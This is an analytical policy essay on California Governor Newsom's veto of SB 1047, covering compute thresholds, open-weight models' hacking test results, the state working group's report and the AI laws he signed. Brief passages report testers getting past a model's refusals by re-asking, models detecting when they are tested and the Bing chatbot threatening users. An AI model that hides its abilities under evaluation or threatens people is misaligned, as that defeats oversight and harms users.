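Some models well below SB 1047's threshold now have abilities that could contribute to critical harm, and the evidence is strongest for hacking. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4-Pro did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model released five months earlier. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

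V4-Pro did worse on longer attacks. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when new. But a full attempt with V4-Pro cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker could afford many attempts.

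Small models, both general and specialized, can therefore be dangerous, but it is much more doubtful that they are as dangerous as the largest ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. It thought the true gap might be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best models. For hacking, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

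A six-month gap matters when models' abilities can jump. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking. This fits Transformer's prediction that new dangers appear first at the frontier. But it only partly supports a compute threshold, because the developers of the leading closed models now rarely publish their training compute, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the jump came from size.

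A somewhat weaker open model, which anyone can run privately, might well cause more harm than a stronger closed one. A company that runs its own model can monitor users, ban some of them and withdraw the model. Once a developer releases an open model, it can do none of this, and users can often remove the remaining safeguards. This is the best argument for Newsom's stronger claim, but it depends on how developers release a model, which his message did not mention. Defenders can also use the stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open models catch up, which could reduce the harm.

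Data on actual attacks do not settle whether a model's size predicts its danger. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to states use AI in cyberattacks. Much of it comes from AI companies, which can see misuse of the models they host but not of models that attackers download and run privately. Their reports therefore probably understate the role of cheap open models. By contrast, polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But such polls would miss most attacks on companies and power grids, which were the kind SB 1047 was about.

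### Revising the threshold

The usual reply is that a law can change its threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours compute thresholds, points to the EU's AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk and lets the European Commission change that number without the full approval of Parliament. SB 1047's yearly updates would have worked similarly. Even Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, suggests thresholds that change over time as one remedy, along with other ways of choosing which models to examine.

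Whether a threshold should rise or fall is less clear. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a regulator with limited staff might want to raise it. Heim and Koessler recognized both pressures and suggested adding other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users, as compute becomes less informative.

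SB 1047 had a more specific problem: its $100 million minimum was fixed, so models would have needed more computing power to reach it as computing became cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At their price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million would have bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations at first and nearly 3 × 10^26 two years later. Their price was on the low side, but a higher one would not change the trend. Unless the Legislature intervened, the bill would have covered only larger and larger models while smaller ones became more capable.

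Newsom could have based a good objection on this, and the remedy would have been to lower the minimum or let the state adjust it. Neither this nor the rest of the research shows that size is useless as a trigger. Training compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability since 2024, but a developer still knows it in advance, and it still separates a few very large projects from thousands of small ones. Newsom evidently came to accept compute thresholds for some purposes, since SB 53 has one too.

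### Rare catastrophes

Almost all of this research measures models' abilities, while SB 1047 was about AI-enabled catastrophes, which may never have happened. Researchers can correlate compute with test scores because they have hundreds of scores, but without a similar set of catastrophes, nobody can estimate from data how much more likely a disaster becomes when compute doubles.

A record free of catastrophes would also be weak evidence that large models are safe. Suppose regulators had watched 33 models, the number above 10^25 operations on Epoch AI's 2025 list, and none had caused a catastrophe. If each model carried the same independent risk, that record would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of almost 9 percent per model. Few people would accept a risk of mass casualties anywhere near that high. There are far more small models, so even a tiny risk from each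 could add up.

Capability tests measure danger more directly than size does, but they also have limits. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, which makes an attack easier than it would be in reality. Its testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which makes those models look weaker. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A test can show that a model can carry out part of an attack, but not how many people will try or whether they will complete the steps that require a laboratory.

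## What Newsom meant by regulation based on evidence

Newsom wanted any California-only law on AI to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he faulted SB 1047 for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He defined neither phrase. A trajectory analysis would presumably show lawmakers how fast dangerous abilities are developing and when they might arrive.

This standard can be read strictly, to cover only risks that have already appeared, or loosely, to also accept test results and well-founded forecasts as evidence. Newsom gave some support to both readings, since he refused to wait for a catastrophe but also wrote approvingly of guarding against "demonstrable risks". SB 1047 might have met the loose standard but could hardly have met the strict one.

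As examples of good practice, Newsom cited the guidance the US AI Safety Institute was developing on national security risks, and his own agencies' analyses of how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure. Both were unfinished and he quoted no findings from either, so he was citing efforts to collect evidence rather than evidence against the bill.

### The federal institute and the state's analyses

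The institute's name and mission soon changed under President Trump. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would be the AI industry's main contact in the federal government, assess foreign AI systems and help resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

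Under voluntary agreements with developers, it would still test AI models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list is close to SB 1047's definition of critical harm. So even an administration hostile to AI regulation counted the bill's main subjects as demonstrable risks.

In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But its head resigned in July, three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS' *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some work continued with outside partners. In October the company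 Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls CAISSI.

Newsom had therefore relied on a source of evidence that a new president could redirect. The change would have affected SB 1047 too, since the bill tied its auditing rules to the institute's guidance. But the bill would still have required developers to write safety protocols, test their models and hire outside auditors, whatever the federal government did.

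California's Office of Emergency Services carried out the state's own analyses. At the time of the veto, it was studying risks to the energy system with frontier AI companies and had brought power suppliers together to share information about threats. Newsom directed it to examine water systems the following year and communications after that, according to the governor's office. SB 896, which he signed the same day as the veto, legally required this work and extended it to threats that could cause mass casualties.

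The Legislature was to receive only a high-level summary of the analyses. Keeping a power grid's weak points secret makes sense, but outsiders then have difficulty judging whether the analyses support the governor's view of AI. The experts Newsom asked for advice did not discuss the analyses in their final report.

### From three experts to a working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom's office named three people who would help the state develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organization; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. They went on to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Twenty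 other scholars, mostly from the same three institutions, helped them write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The draft came out on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

Li was the most contentious choice, because she had publicly opposed SB 1047. In a Fortune commentary, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, discourage open-source work and hold back university research. She called its threshold "arbitrary" and objected that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Some of her arguments were weak. She feared that a "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on models that might disappear, but the final text required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. She also acknowledged that no academic model of the time reached the threshold.

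Li also had a business interest. Fortune (2024) noted in its report on the veto that her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The author's note on her own August article described her only as a computer scientist. SB 1047 probably would not have applied to World Labs soon, since the company would first have had to spend more than $100 million on computing power for a single model, but the founder of an AI company has reason to care about future rules.

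Other contributors to the California report had also taken positions. Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez, both of Berkeley, were the first two of 228 signatories of *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which said the bill was not "grounded in evidence". Gonzalez became a senior adviser to the working group, and Stoica reviewed its draft. Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Five of that statement's 17 authors, including Li, later worked on the report. Newsom's message resembles the statement, but that does not prove he borrowed from it. Transformer observed a sudden rise in such language among academics, executives and politicians around that time.

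*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, criticized the 2024 statement for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies. Two of the five, Li and Percy Liang, were later in the working group. A note added to the statement in October 2024 said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies.

The working group dealt with independence mainly through a disclaimer, which said that its members wrote in their "own, independent capacity" and that the report did not represent the views of their institutions. The list of contributors gave their universities and research organizations but no business interests. This approach protects the institutions more than readers, who would want to know whether any contributors had a stake in an AI company. The group wanted more disclosure from those who test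 AI models, including whether the developer pays them.

The draft was open to public comment and had 24 named reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has long warned of extreme risks from AI. The final report also differed from Li's article in ways that make it hard to dismiss as just her opinion.

### What the group counted as evidence

Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research and companies' test results but ran no experiments. They relied heavily on the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led. They thought the science of testing AI was too immature to give priority to randomized trials, as medicine often does. They also accepted computer simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave. They argued, for example, that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do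 extensive harm.

This is the loose reading of Newsom's standard, and the group defended it with three main historical cases:

- *The internet.* Researchers warned about weak security in the 1970s, while the network was still small. In 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program that infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial technology, its insecure design was hard to change.
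- *Tobacco.* Cigarette companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in private research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Much of the truth came out only through lawsuits.
- *Fossil fuels.* From the 1960s to the 1980s, oil companies' own studies and models predicted global warming fairly well. Regulators who had seen and checked this work could have acted on forecasts, before the damage was visible.

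These cases show that waiting for harm can have serious consequences and that companies may hide what they know. They do not show how often early warnings are right, because the warnings proved correct in all three. The group added short accounts of pesticides, building codes and seat belts as examples of rules that worked. It included no case of a government regulating a new technology because of a fear that later proved unfounded, the kind of mistake Newsom said he wanted to avoid.

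The group reported that evidence of some catastrophic AI risks had grown since the veto, and even since its own draft. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one evaluation, and Google had said that a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro might significantly assist major cyberattacks. The group also cited Anthropic's new safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and signs that models can often detect when they are being tested. Much of this evidence came from the companies that built the models.

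### The group's advice

The group took no position on any bill, including SB 1047. Most of its advice was about getting more information from AI companies, under the motto "trust but verify".

The group drew on an index that scored 14 large developers on what they made public. The average score was 32 percent for disclosing where they got their training data, 31 percent for how they reduced risks and 15 percent for what happened once people used their models. The group wanted companies to disclose more about all three, and about security and pre-release testing. It generally preferred publication to confidential reports to the government, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm.

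Since companies can publish misleading information, the group also wanted outsiders to assess risks. Many companies' terms of service forbid the probing that safety researchers do, so the group proposed a "safe harbor" that would legally protect people who test models in good faith. SB 1047 would instead have required developers to hire an auditor every year. An auditor can inspect internal records that an outside researcher cannot, but depends on the developer for payment.

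The group also suggested that whistleblower protection might cover contractors, as well as reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. For instance, a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. For incident reporting, the group recommended a system like those for aviation accidents and vaccine side effects. Developers would have to report certain harms, and users could report them voluntarily. The group said the definition of an incident should be narrow at first so that officials wouldn't be overwhelmed by trivial reports. It also warned that people often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it.

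Its advice on thresholds bears most directly on the veto. The group compared four things that a law could measure:

| What the law measures | Example | The group's view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Generally a poor choice, since small firms can build influential models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Not enough alone, but useful as a first filter |
| The model's abilities | Results of hacking tests | Promising, but few tests are trustworthy enough |
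| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may not know it |

Newsom could find support here for his doubts about using a model's size to judge its risk. The group wrote that training compute has "limited predictive power" for risk, partly because it doesn't reflect how people obtain and use a model. The group also wanted the state to be able to replace a measure altogether, whereas SB 1047 would have let officials change only the compute figures.

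The group did not endorse his alternative, however. It pointed out that a developer can estimate compute before training, while nobody knows a model's impact until after release. A law based only on impact or deployment context therefore could not easily require safety work before release, which was the main purpose of SB 1047. The group called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and, like Heim and Koessler, thought compute could serve as a first filter. Its report describes the bill's threshold as $100 million in training costs and omits the second condition of 10^26 operations.

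The working group received more than 60 comments on its draft. Academia, business and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. Some commenters thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, since AI developers already publish safety reports. Commenters disagreed about what to do about compute thresholds, though all of them acknowledged serious flaws. In the final version, the group strengthened its criticism of using compute alone and added the new evidence on risks. It also added a discussion of whether mandatory disclosure might violate free speech, and paid more attention to models that companies use internally before releasing them.

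### Whether it was a trajectory analysis

Newsom's office presented the final report as fulfilling his request. Its press release, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), repeated the phrase "trajectory analysis" from 2024 and praised a framework based on "empirical, science-based analysis" of AI's capabilities and risks. The group itself described its task as helping California find an effective approach to governing generative AI, and did not mention a trajectory.

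About two pages of the report describe how AI changed between the veto and June 2025, with models reasoning in more steps, acting more independently and scoring higher on tests of dangerous knowledge. They do not project that trend forward or estimate when a model might cross a danger threshold. The group repeated that experts disagree about whether future progress will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that there is partial evidence for each view.

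A real trajectory analysis would have to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The report cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year, which allows a crude prediction. Training GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. With fourfold annual growth, a leading model would pass 10^26 operations about 1.1 years later, in spring 2024. The first model known to have done so, Grok-3, came out in February 2025, more than nine months later than predicted. Predicting what models will be able to do is harder than predicting compute, and predicting harm is harder still.

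The group gave Newsom a good survey of policy options and a short summary of recent progress, but only a small part of the trajectory analysis he had asked for. It also weakened the case for requiring that analysis by concluding that governments often have to act under uncertainty and may lose the chance to set rules early. If the analysis was a condition for regulating frontier models, California had still not met it when Newsom signed SB 53 that September, a law that drew on the group's advice.

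### How much evidence a law should need

Those who want rules to follow demonstrated risk are reasonably concerned that laws cost money to obey and are hard to repeal, and that legislators who misjudge a danger may burden useful work while missing the real problem. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues warned that major legislation could do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks. They wanted researchers to measure "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. SB 1047's exception for readily available information was a simple version of this idea.

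In a statement on the California State Senate's website, Wiener called the charge that his bill lacked evidence "patently absurd", saying that leading AI experts had helped to write the bill. That is an argument from expertise, and other well-known experts opposed the bill.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell made a stronger case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that evidence about new dangers tends to arrive late. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. They also argued that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies against putting safety concerns in writing because a court might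 later see them, so some of the evidence a government waits for may never be recorded.

They proposed passing rules that produce evidence, and listed 15 goals for such rules, including risk assessments, outside review, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. SB 1047 would have advanced at least nine of the 15 in some form. By their assessment, the United States had fully achieved only one goal as of February 2025, a government institute for AI. Four months later, Lutnick changed the institute's mission.

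This reasoning does not justify the whole of SB 1047. The paper accepts that limited knowledge can justify delaying prohibitions, and the bill prohibited the release of unreasonably risky models. The paper's comparison with the tobacco industry also does not prove anything about AI, because a company may ask for more research in order to cause delay and still be right that the research is lacking.

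Their point about who holds the evidence still applies. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complained that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by developers or by firms the developers select. That is an overstatement, since government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, but they depend largely on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models.

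The two sides disagree less about what to do than about how to describe it. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues had themselves proposed a "blueprint" matching possible discoveries, such as a specific dangerous ability, with policy responses agreed in advance. Transformer compared this to the "if-then commitments" that several AI companies had already made. For example, a company might promise that if a model can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, the company will not release it until such use can be reliably prevented. Transformer argued that SB 1047 would have made companies write and keep such commitments, without fixing the triggers in law before anyone knew what the right ones were. Someone who wants proof of danger before the state restricts a model could support that arrangement, because the strictest limits would apply only once testing had given a reason for them.

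## The AI bills Newsom signed in the same session

Newsom signed nearly every other AI bill that reached him in September 2024, and his veto message described them as dealing with "specific, known risks". They are useful to compare with SB 1047 because he decided on all of them within a few weeks. If the standards in his message explain the veto, the bills he signed should mostly meet those standards.

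Newsom's staff seem to have miscounted the AI bills he signed. The press release that the Office of the Governor of California published with the veto refers to 17 bills signed over the previous 30 days, but it lists 18. Newsom signed one of these, SB 896, on the day of the veto, so his staff may have written the figure before he signed it. *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, published by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, also counts 18, but it omits AB 1008, on personal data in AI systems, and includes AB 2905, which requires automatic dialling services to say whether AI generated a recorded message. Including both bills brings the total to 19.

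The table sorts the 18 bills on the governor's list by subject.

| Subject | Bills | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Political committees must disclose AI-made content in their advertisements. Platforms with at least a million California users must remove or label deceptive election content that people report. Nobody may knowingly distribute certain deceptive election material in the 120 days before a vote, up from 60. |
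| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | SB 926, SB 981, AB 1831, SB 1381 | Making and distributing a realistic sexual fake of a real person becomes a crime if it causes serious distress. Social media platforms must let people report such images. Child pornography law extends to AI-made material. |
| Performers' likenesses | AB 2602, AB 1836 | Vague contract terms on digital replicas do not bind a performer who had no lawyer or union. Using the replica of a dead celebrity requires consent. |
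| Transparency | SB 942, AB 2013 | Large providers must mark AI-made media. Developers must describe their training data. |
| Health care | SB 1120, AB 3030 | Insurers' software may not replace a clinician's decision. Providers must disclose AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information. |
| State use, schools, privacy and definitions | SB 896, AB 2876, SB 1288, AB 1008, AB 2885 | The state studies risks to infrastructure and labels its own AI messages. Education officials consider AI literacy, and a working group looks at AI in schools. Privacy law covers data inside AI systems. State law gets a uniform definition of AI. |

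MultiState contrasts SB 1047's "model-based approach" with the signed bills, which it says focus on how people use AI. That is broadly right and fits Newsom's preference for judging AI by the context in which it is deployed. But SB 942 and AB 2013 impose duties on developers, largely regardless of how people use their systems.

### SB 942 and the million-user threshold

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, should help people find out whether an image, video or recording came from AI. It originally applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that was open to the public in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users.

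TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* sets out the main duties. A provider had to offer a free tool for checking whether its own system had made or altered a file, and give users the option of a visible label. As far as was technically feasible and reasonable, it also had to put a hidden marking in every image, video or recording to identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. The act's definition included systems that write text, but the text itself needed no marking. If a provider learned that a licensee had disabled the marking, the provider had 96 hours to revoke the licence.

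Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue. A provider that ignored one duty for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million, far less than the largest fines SB 1047 would have allowed.

Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 imposed its standards on basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it" describes SB 942 better. SB 942's duties depended on the number of users, so a system with two million users had to mark a birthday card as well as a fake recording of a candidate, while one with 50,000 users had no duties even if most of them were swindlers. User count is relevant to risk because a popular tool can put more fakes into circulation, and the working group later called it a promising measure of impact. But it doesn't show the context in which a system is deployed.

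Newsom's worry about a false sense of security also applies to labels on AI-made pictures, since people who get used to seeing them may assume that a picture without one is real. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942, later said the original law had not dealt with the risk that visible labels make unlabelled content look authentic. His statement is printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

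SB 942 was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). AB 853, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 according to DLA Piper (2025), delayed it to 2 August 2026. The new date coincided with the start of similar European Union rules, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. AB 853 also added duties for large online platforms and AI hosting sites from 2027, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

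The law stayed in that form for about eight weeks, until Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026. SB 1000 took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it abolished the million-user threshold, so the law now covers any generative AI system open to the public in California. It also dropped the visible label and let providers use another company's checking tool. Becker explained that the technology for marking content had changed and the old text no longer described it accurately.

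Newsom wrote in 2024 that regulation must keep pace with technology, yet he signed SB 942, which fixed technical details in statute. The Legislature had to amend the law twice in two years. When it turned out to exclude too many providers, the Legislature broadened its coverage and Newsom signed the change. He could have sought the same remedy for SB 1047's gap on small models.

### AB 2013 and training data

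Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required anyone who develops a generative AI system and makes it available to Californians to describe its training data on a website. The law has no size or user threshold, according to Cooley's *California’s New AI Laws Focus on Training Data, Content Transparency* (2024). A court described the required disclosure as a "high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses twelve topics, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

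The act's definition of "developer" includes companies that substantially modify someone else's system for public use. *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, therefore suggests that the act could cover shopping assistants, customer service chatbots and virtual fitting rooms. The act has no penalty of its own, so the state would presumably have to enforce it through California's general law on unfair business practices.

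The law's requirements depend little on risk. It exempts certain systems used for security, for operating aircraft and for national security (BillTrack50, 2024). A clothing shop that substantially modifies a model so that customers can try on coats has to publish a summary, while the maker of an AI system that helps fly a plane may not have to. There are decent reasons for the exemptions, such as military secrecy, but a law based on Newsom's standards would be unlikely to start with low-risk uses like the clothing shop's.

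AB 2013's defenders can argue that a disclosure rule needs less justification because it burdens companies less. Musk's company xAI disagreed about the burden and sued the state in late 2025. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the company's two main complaints. xAI said the law destroyed trade secrets, because its datasets were valuable for being secret, and it objected to the state forcing it to speak. Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024) had already warned that the text did not expressly let developers leave out trade secrets.

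In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

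The Knight Institute argued in its appeal brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that large technology companies control what the public knows about AI and that transparency laws can reduce that control. The summaries may not reduce it much. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A summary might tell her where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Still, Simpson thinks a win for xAI could set a precedent that weakens transparency laws across the country.

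### SB 1120 and health insurance

SB 1120 comes closest to the kind of law Newsom said he wanted. It applies to health plans and disability insurers that use "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software" to review whether a patient's treatment is medically necessary, regardless of the model's size. All three factors in the veto message apply to such a system, because it works in a sensitive environment, influences critical decisions and handles medical records.

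Under SB 1120, a licensed physician or another competent health care professional must decide whether treatment is necessary, and the AI software that health plans use in their reviews must not discriminate between patients, according to BillTrack50. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* adds that the law appears to cover reviews before, during and after treatment, and that it sets disclosure and audit requirements. The law took effect on 1 January 2025. A health plan that wilfully breaks it commits a crime, as Plural Policy (2024) notes. That sanction is harsher than any in SB 942 or AB 2013, which suggests that Newsom did not object to strict enforcement in itself.

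The evidence behind SB 1120 was less exact than its design. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports that insurers denied about a quarter of claims in California in 2024. That figure explains why people were angry with insurers, but not how often software caused a wrongful denial. The bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Health care coverage* (2024), relied on general weaknesses of AI, arguing that its training data often contain bias, that its inferences are hard to follow, and that without human oversight the effects in health care "can be catastrophic". These are good reasons for caution, but they are partly a forecast, as were the arguments for SB 1047.

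The law cannot guarantee careful review either. The records may look much the same whether a physician read the whole file or accepted the software's recommendation after a few seconds.

### SB 896 and the infrastructure analyses

Of the 18 bills, only SB 896 deals directly with mass casualties. The California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024) requires the Office of Emergency Services to carry out its infrastructure analyses only "as appropriate". The office gives the governor the full results, along with any appropriate recommendations for new laws or for action by private companies.

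The act also requires state agencies to disclose when they use generative AI to communicate directly with someone about government services or benefits, and to explain how to reach a human employee. The notice must appear at the start of a letter, throughout a chatbot conversation, and at the beginning and end of a recorded voice message. This applies even to a chatbot that only tells people when an office opens. So Newsom did sign a rule that covers very basic functions, though not a stringent one.

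SB 896 binds only the state and has no penalties. It does not require companies to take part in the analyses, share their test results or fix problems. If the office found that a new model could help someone disable a power station, it could recommend action to the governor, who might then persuade the company to address the danger or ask the Legislature for a law. SB 1047 would have made the developer responsible for finding such a danger and acting on it.

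The act's findings suggest that the two bills differed more in force than in purpose. The findings state that the speed of generative AI "necessitates proactive guardrails" and list bioterrorism and cyberattacks among the risks. Newsom evidently considered such dangers serious enough for the state to study, including ones that had not yet caused a disaster.

In 2026 Newsom signed a law against catastrophic risks that fits his preference for regulating uses. AB 1864 requires gene synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, to verify their customers and check what they ship, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). That would make it harder for someone to obtain a dangerous pathogen, whichever AI model had helped with the plan. None of the 18 bills in 2024 did anything comparable.

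### Harms already seen

Newsom's phrase "specific, known risks" fits the bills on sexual deepfakes well, because the harm was already happening. According to the committee analysis of SB 1000, fake nude pictures of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school in February 2024. Websites that produce such pictures received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year.

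There was also good evidence of fraud, one of the problems SB 942 addresses. A company's Hong Kong office lost $25.6 million after someone joined a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. SB 942 might not help in such a case, because a criminal can choose a tool that leaves no marking.

Election deepfakes were in circulation, but their effects were harder to measure. Days before a 2023 election in Slovakia, a fake recording spread in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. According to the committee analysis, the recording influenced the election, but the candidate's subsequent loss does not prove that it changed the result. In July 2024 Musk shared a video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then vice president, and said two days later that it was satire.

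The other bills fit the phrase more loosely or not at all. AB 2885 only defines a term. SB 1288 sets up a working group to find out how schools use AI. AB 2013 gives outsiders information that might help them discover problems, and SB 896 requires the state to look for threats. Newsom signed these bills without insisting on proof of harm, which makes sense if he wanted less evidence for less burdensome laws. That approach is quite defensible, but it would have required him to show that SB 1047 was too burdensome for the evidence available, and he barely tried to do so in his veto message.

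### The election laws in court

Two of the three election laws lasted less than a year. According to Pollard (2025), Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, sued the state in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 17 September 2024. Newsom had signed AB 2655 that day. On 2 October, three days after the veto, Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839, the ban on distributing deceptive election material, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel".

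Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently struck down AB 2839 on 29 August 2025. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) explains that the law singled out speech by its topic and punished only fakes that might hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, leaving flattering fakes legal. It also treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers. Each of these distinctions counts against a law under the First Amendment, so the state had to show that AB 2839 served a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Mendez accepted the state's interest in fair elections but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to serve it and was also too vague.

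Nine days earlier, Mendez had ruled against AB 2655, the law for large platforms. He held in the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. His order barred the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X Corp. and the video site Rumble. The state agreed not to enforce it against other such services either, which left the law with little to regulate.

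AB 2655 combined its triggers sensibly. Its user threshold picked out the large platforms, and the duty then applied only to reported election content at certain times. The threshold served as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler proposed for compute. The courts never ruled on whether the combination worked.

The rulings show a problem with regulating AI by its use, which Newsom did not mention. When the use is speech, a rule about context soon becomes a rule about what people may say on a subject, and American courts distrust such rules. Targeting "specific, known risks" therefore did not guarantee that a law would last. Model-based laws are not safe either, since xAI is also raising free speech arguments against AB 2013.

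### The other AI vetoes

MultiState names four AI bills besides SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed in 2024:

- SB 892 would have barred state agencies from using automated decision tools until the state had adopted a standard for buying them.
- SB 1220 would have stopped state and local agencies from contracting with call centres whose AI systems eliminated jobs or their core tasks.
- AB 2286 would have significantly limited the testing of self-driving trucks.
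- AB 3061 would have required companies with self-driving vehicles to report more data.

All four bills were about particular uses of AI. Self-driving trucks on highways clearly operate in a high-risk environment, so regulating by deployment context was not enough to win Newsom's signature. AB 3061 would also have produced the kind of empirical evidence he asked for in his message on SB 1047. He may have had separate reasons for each veto, such as regulators already working on the subject.

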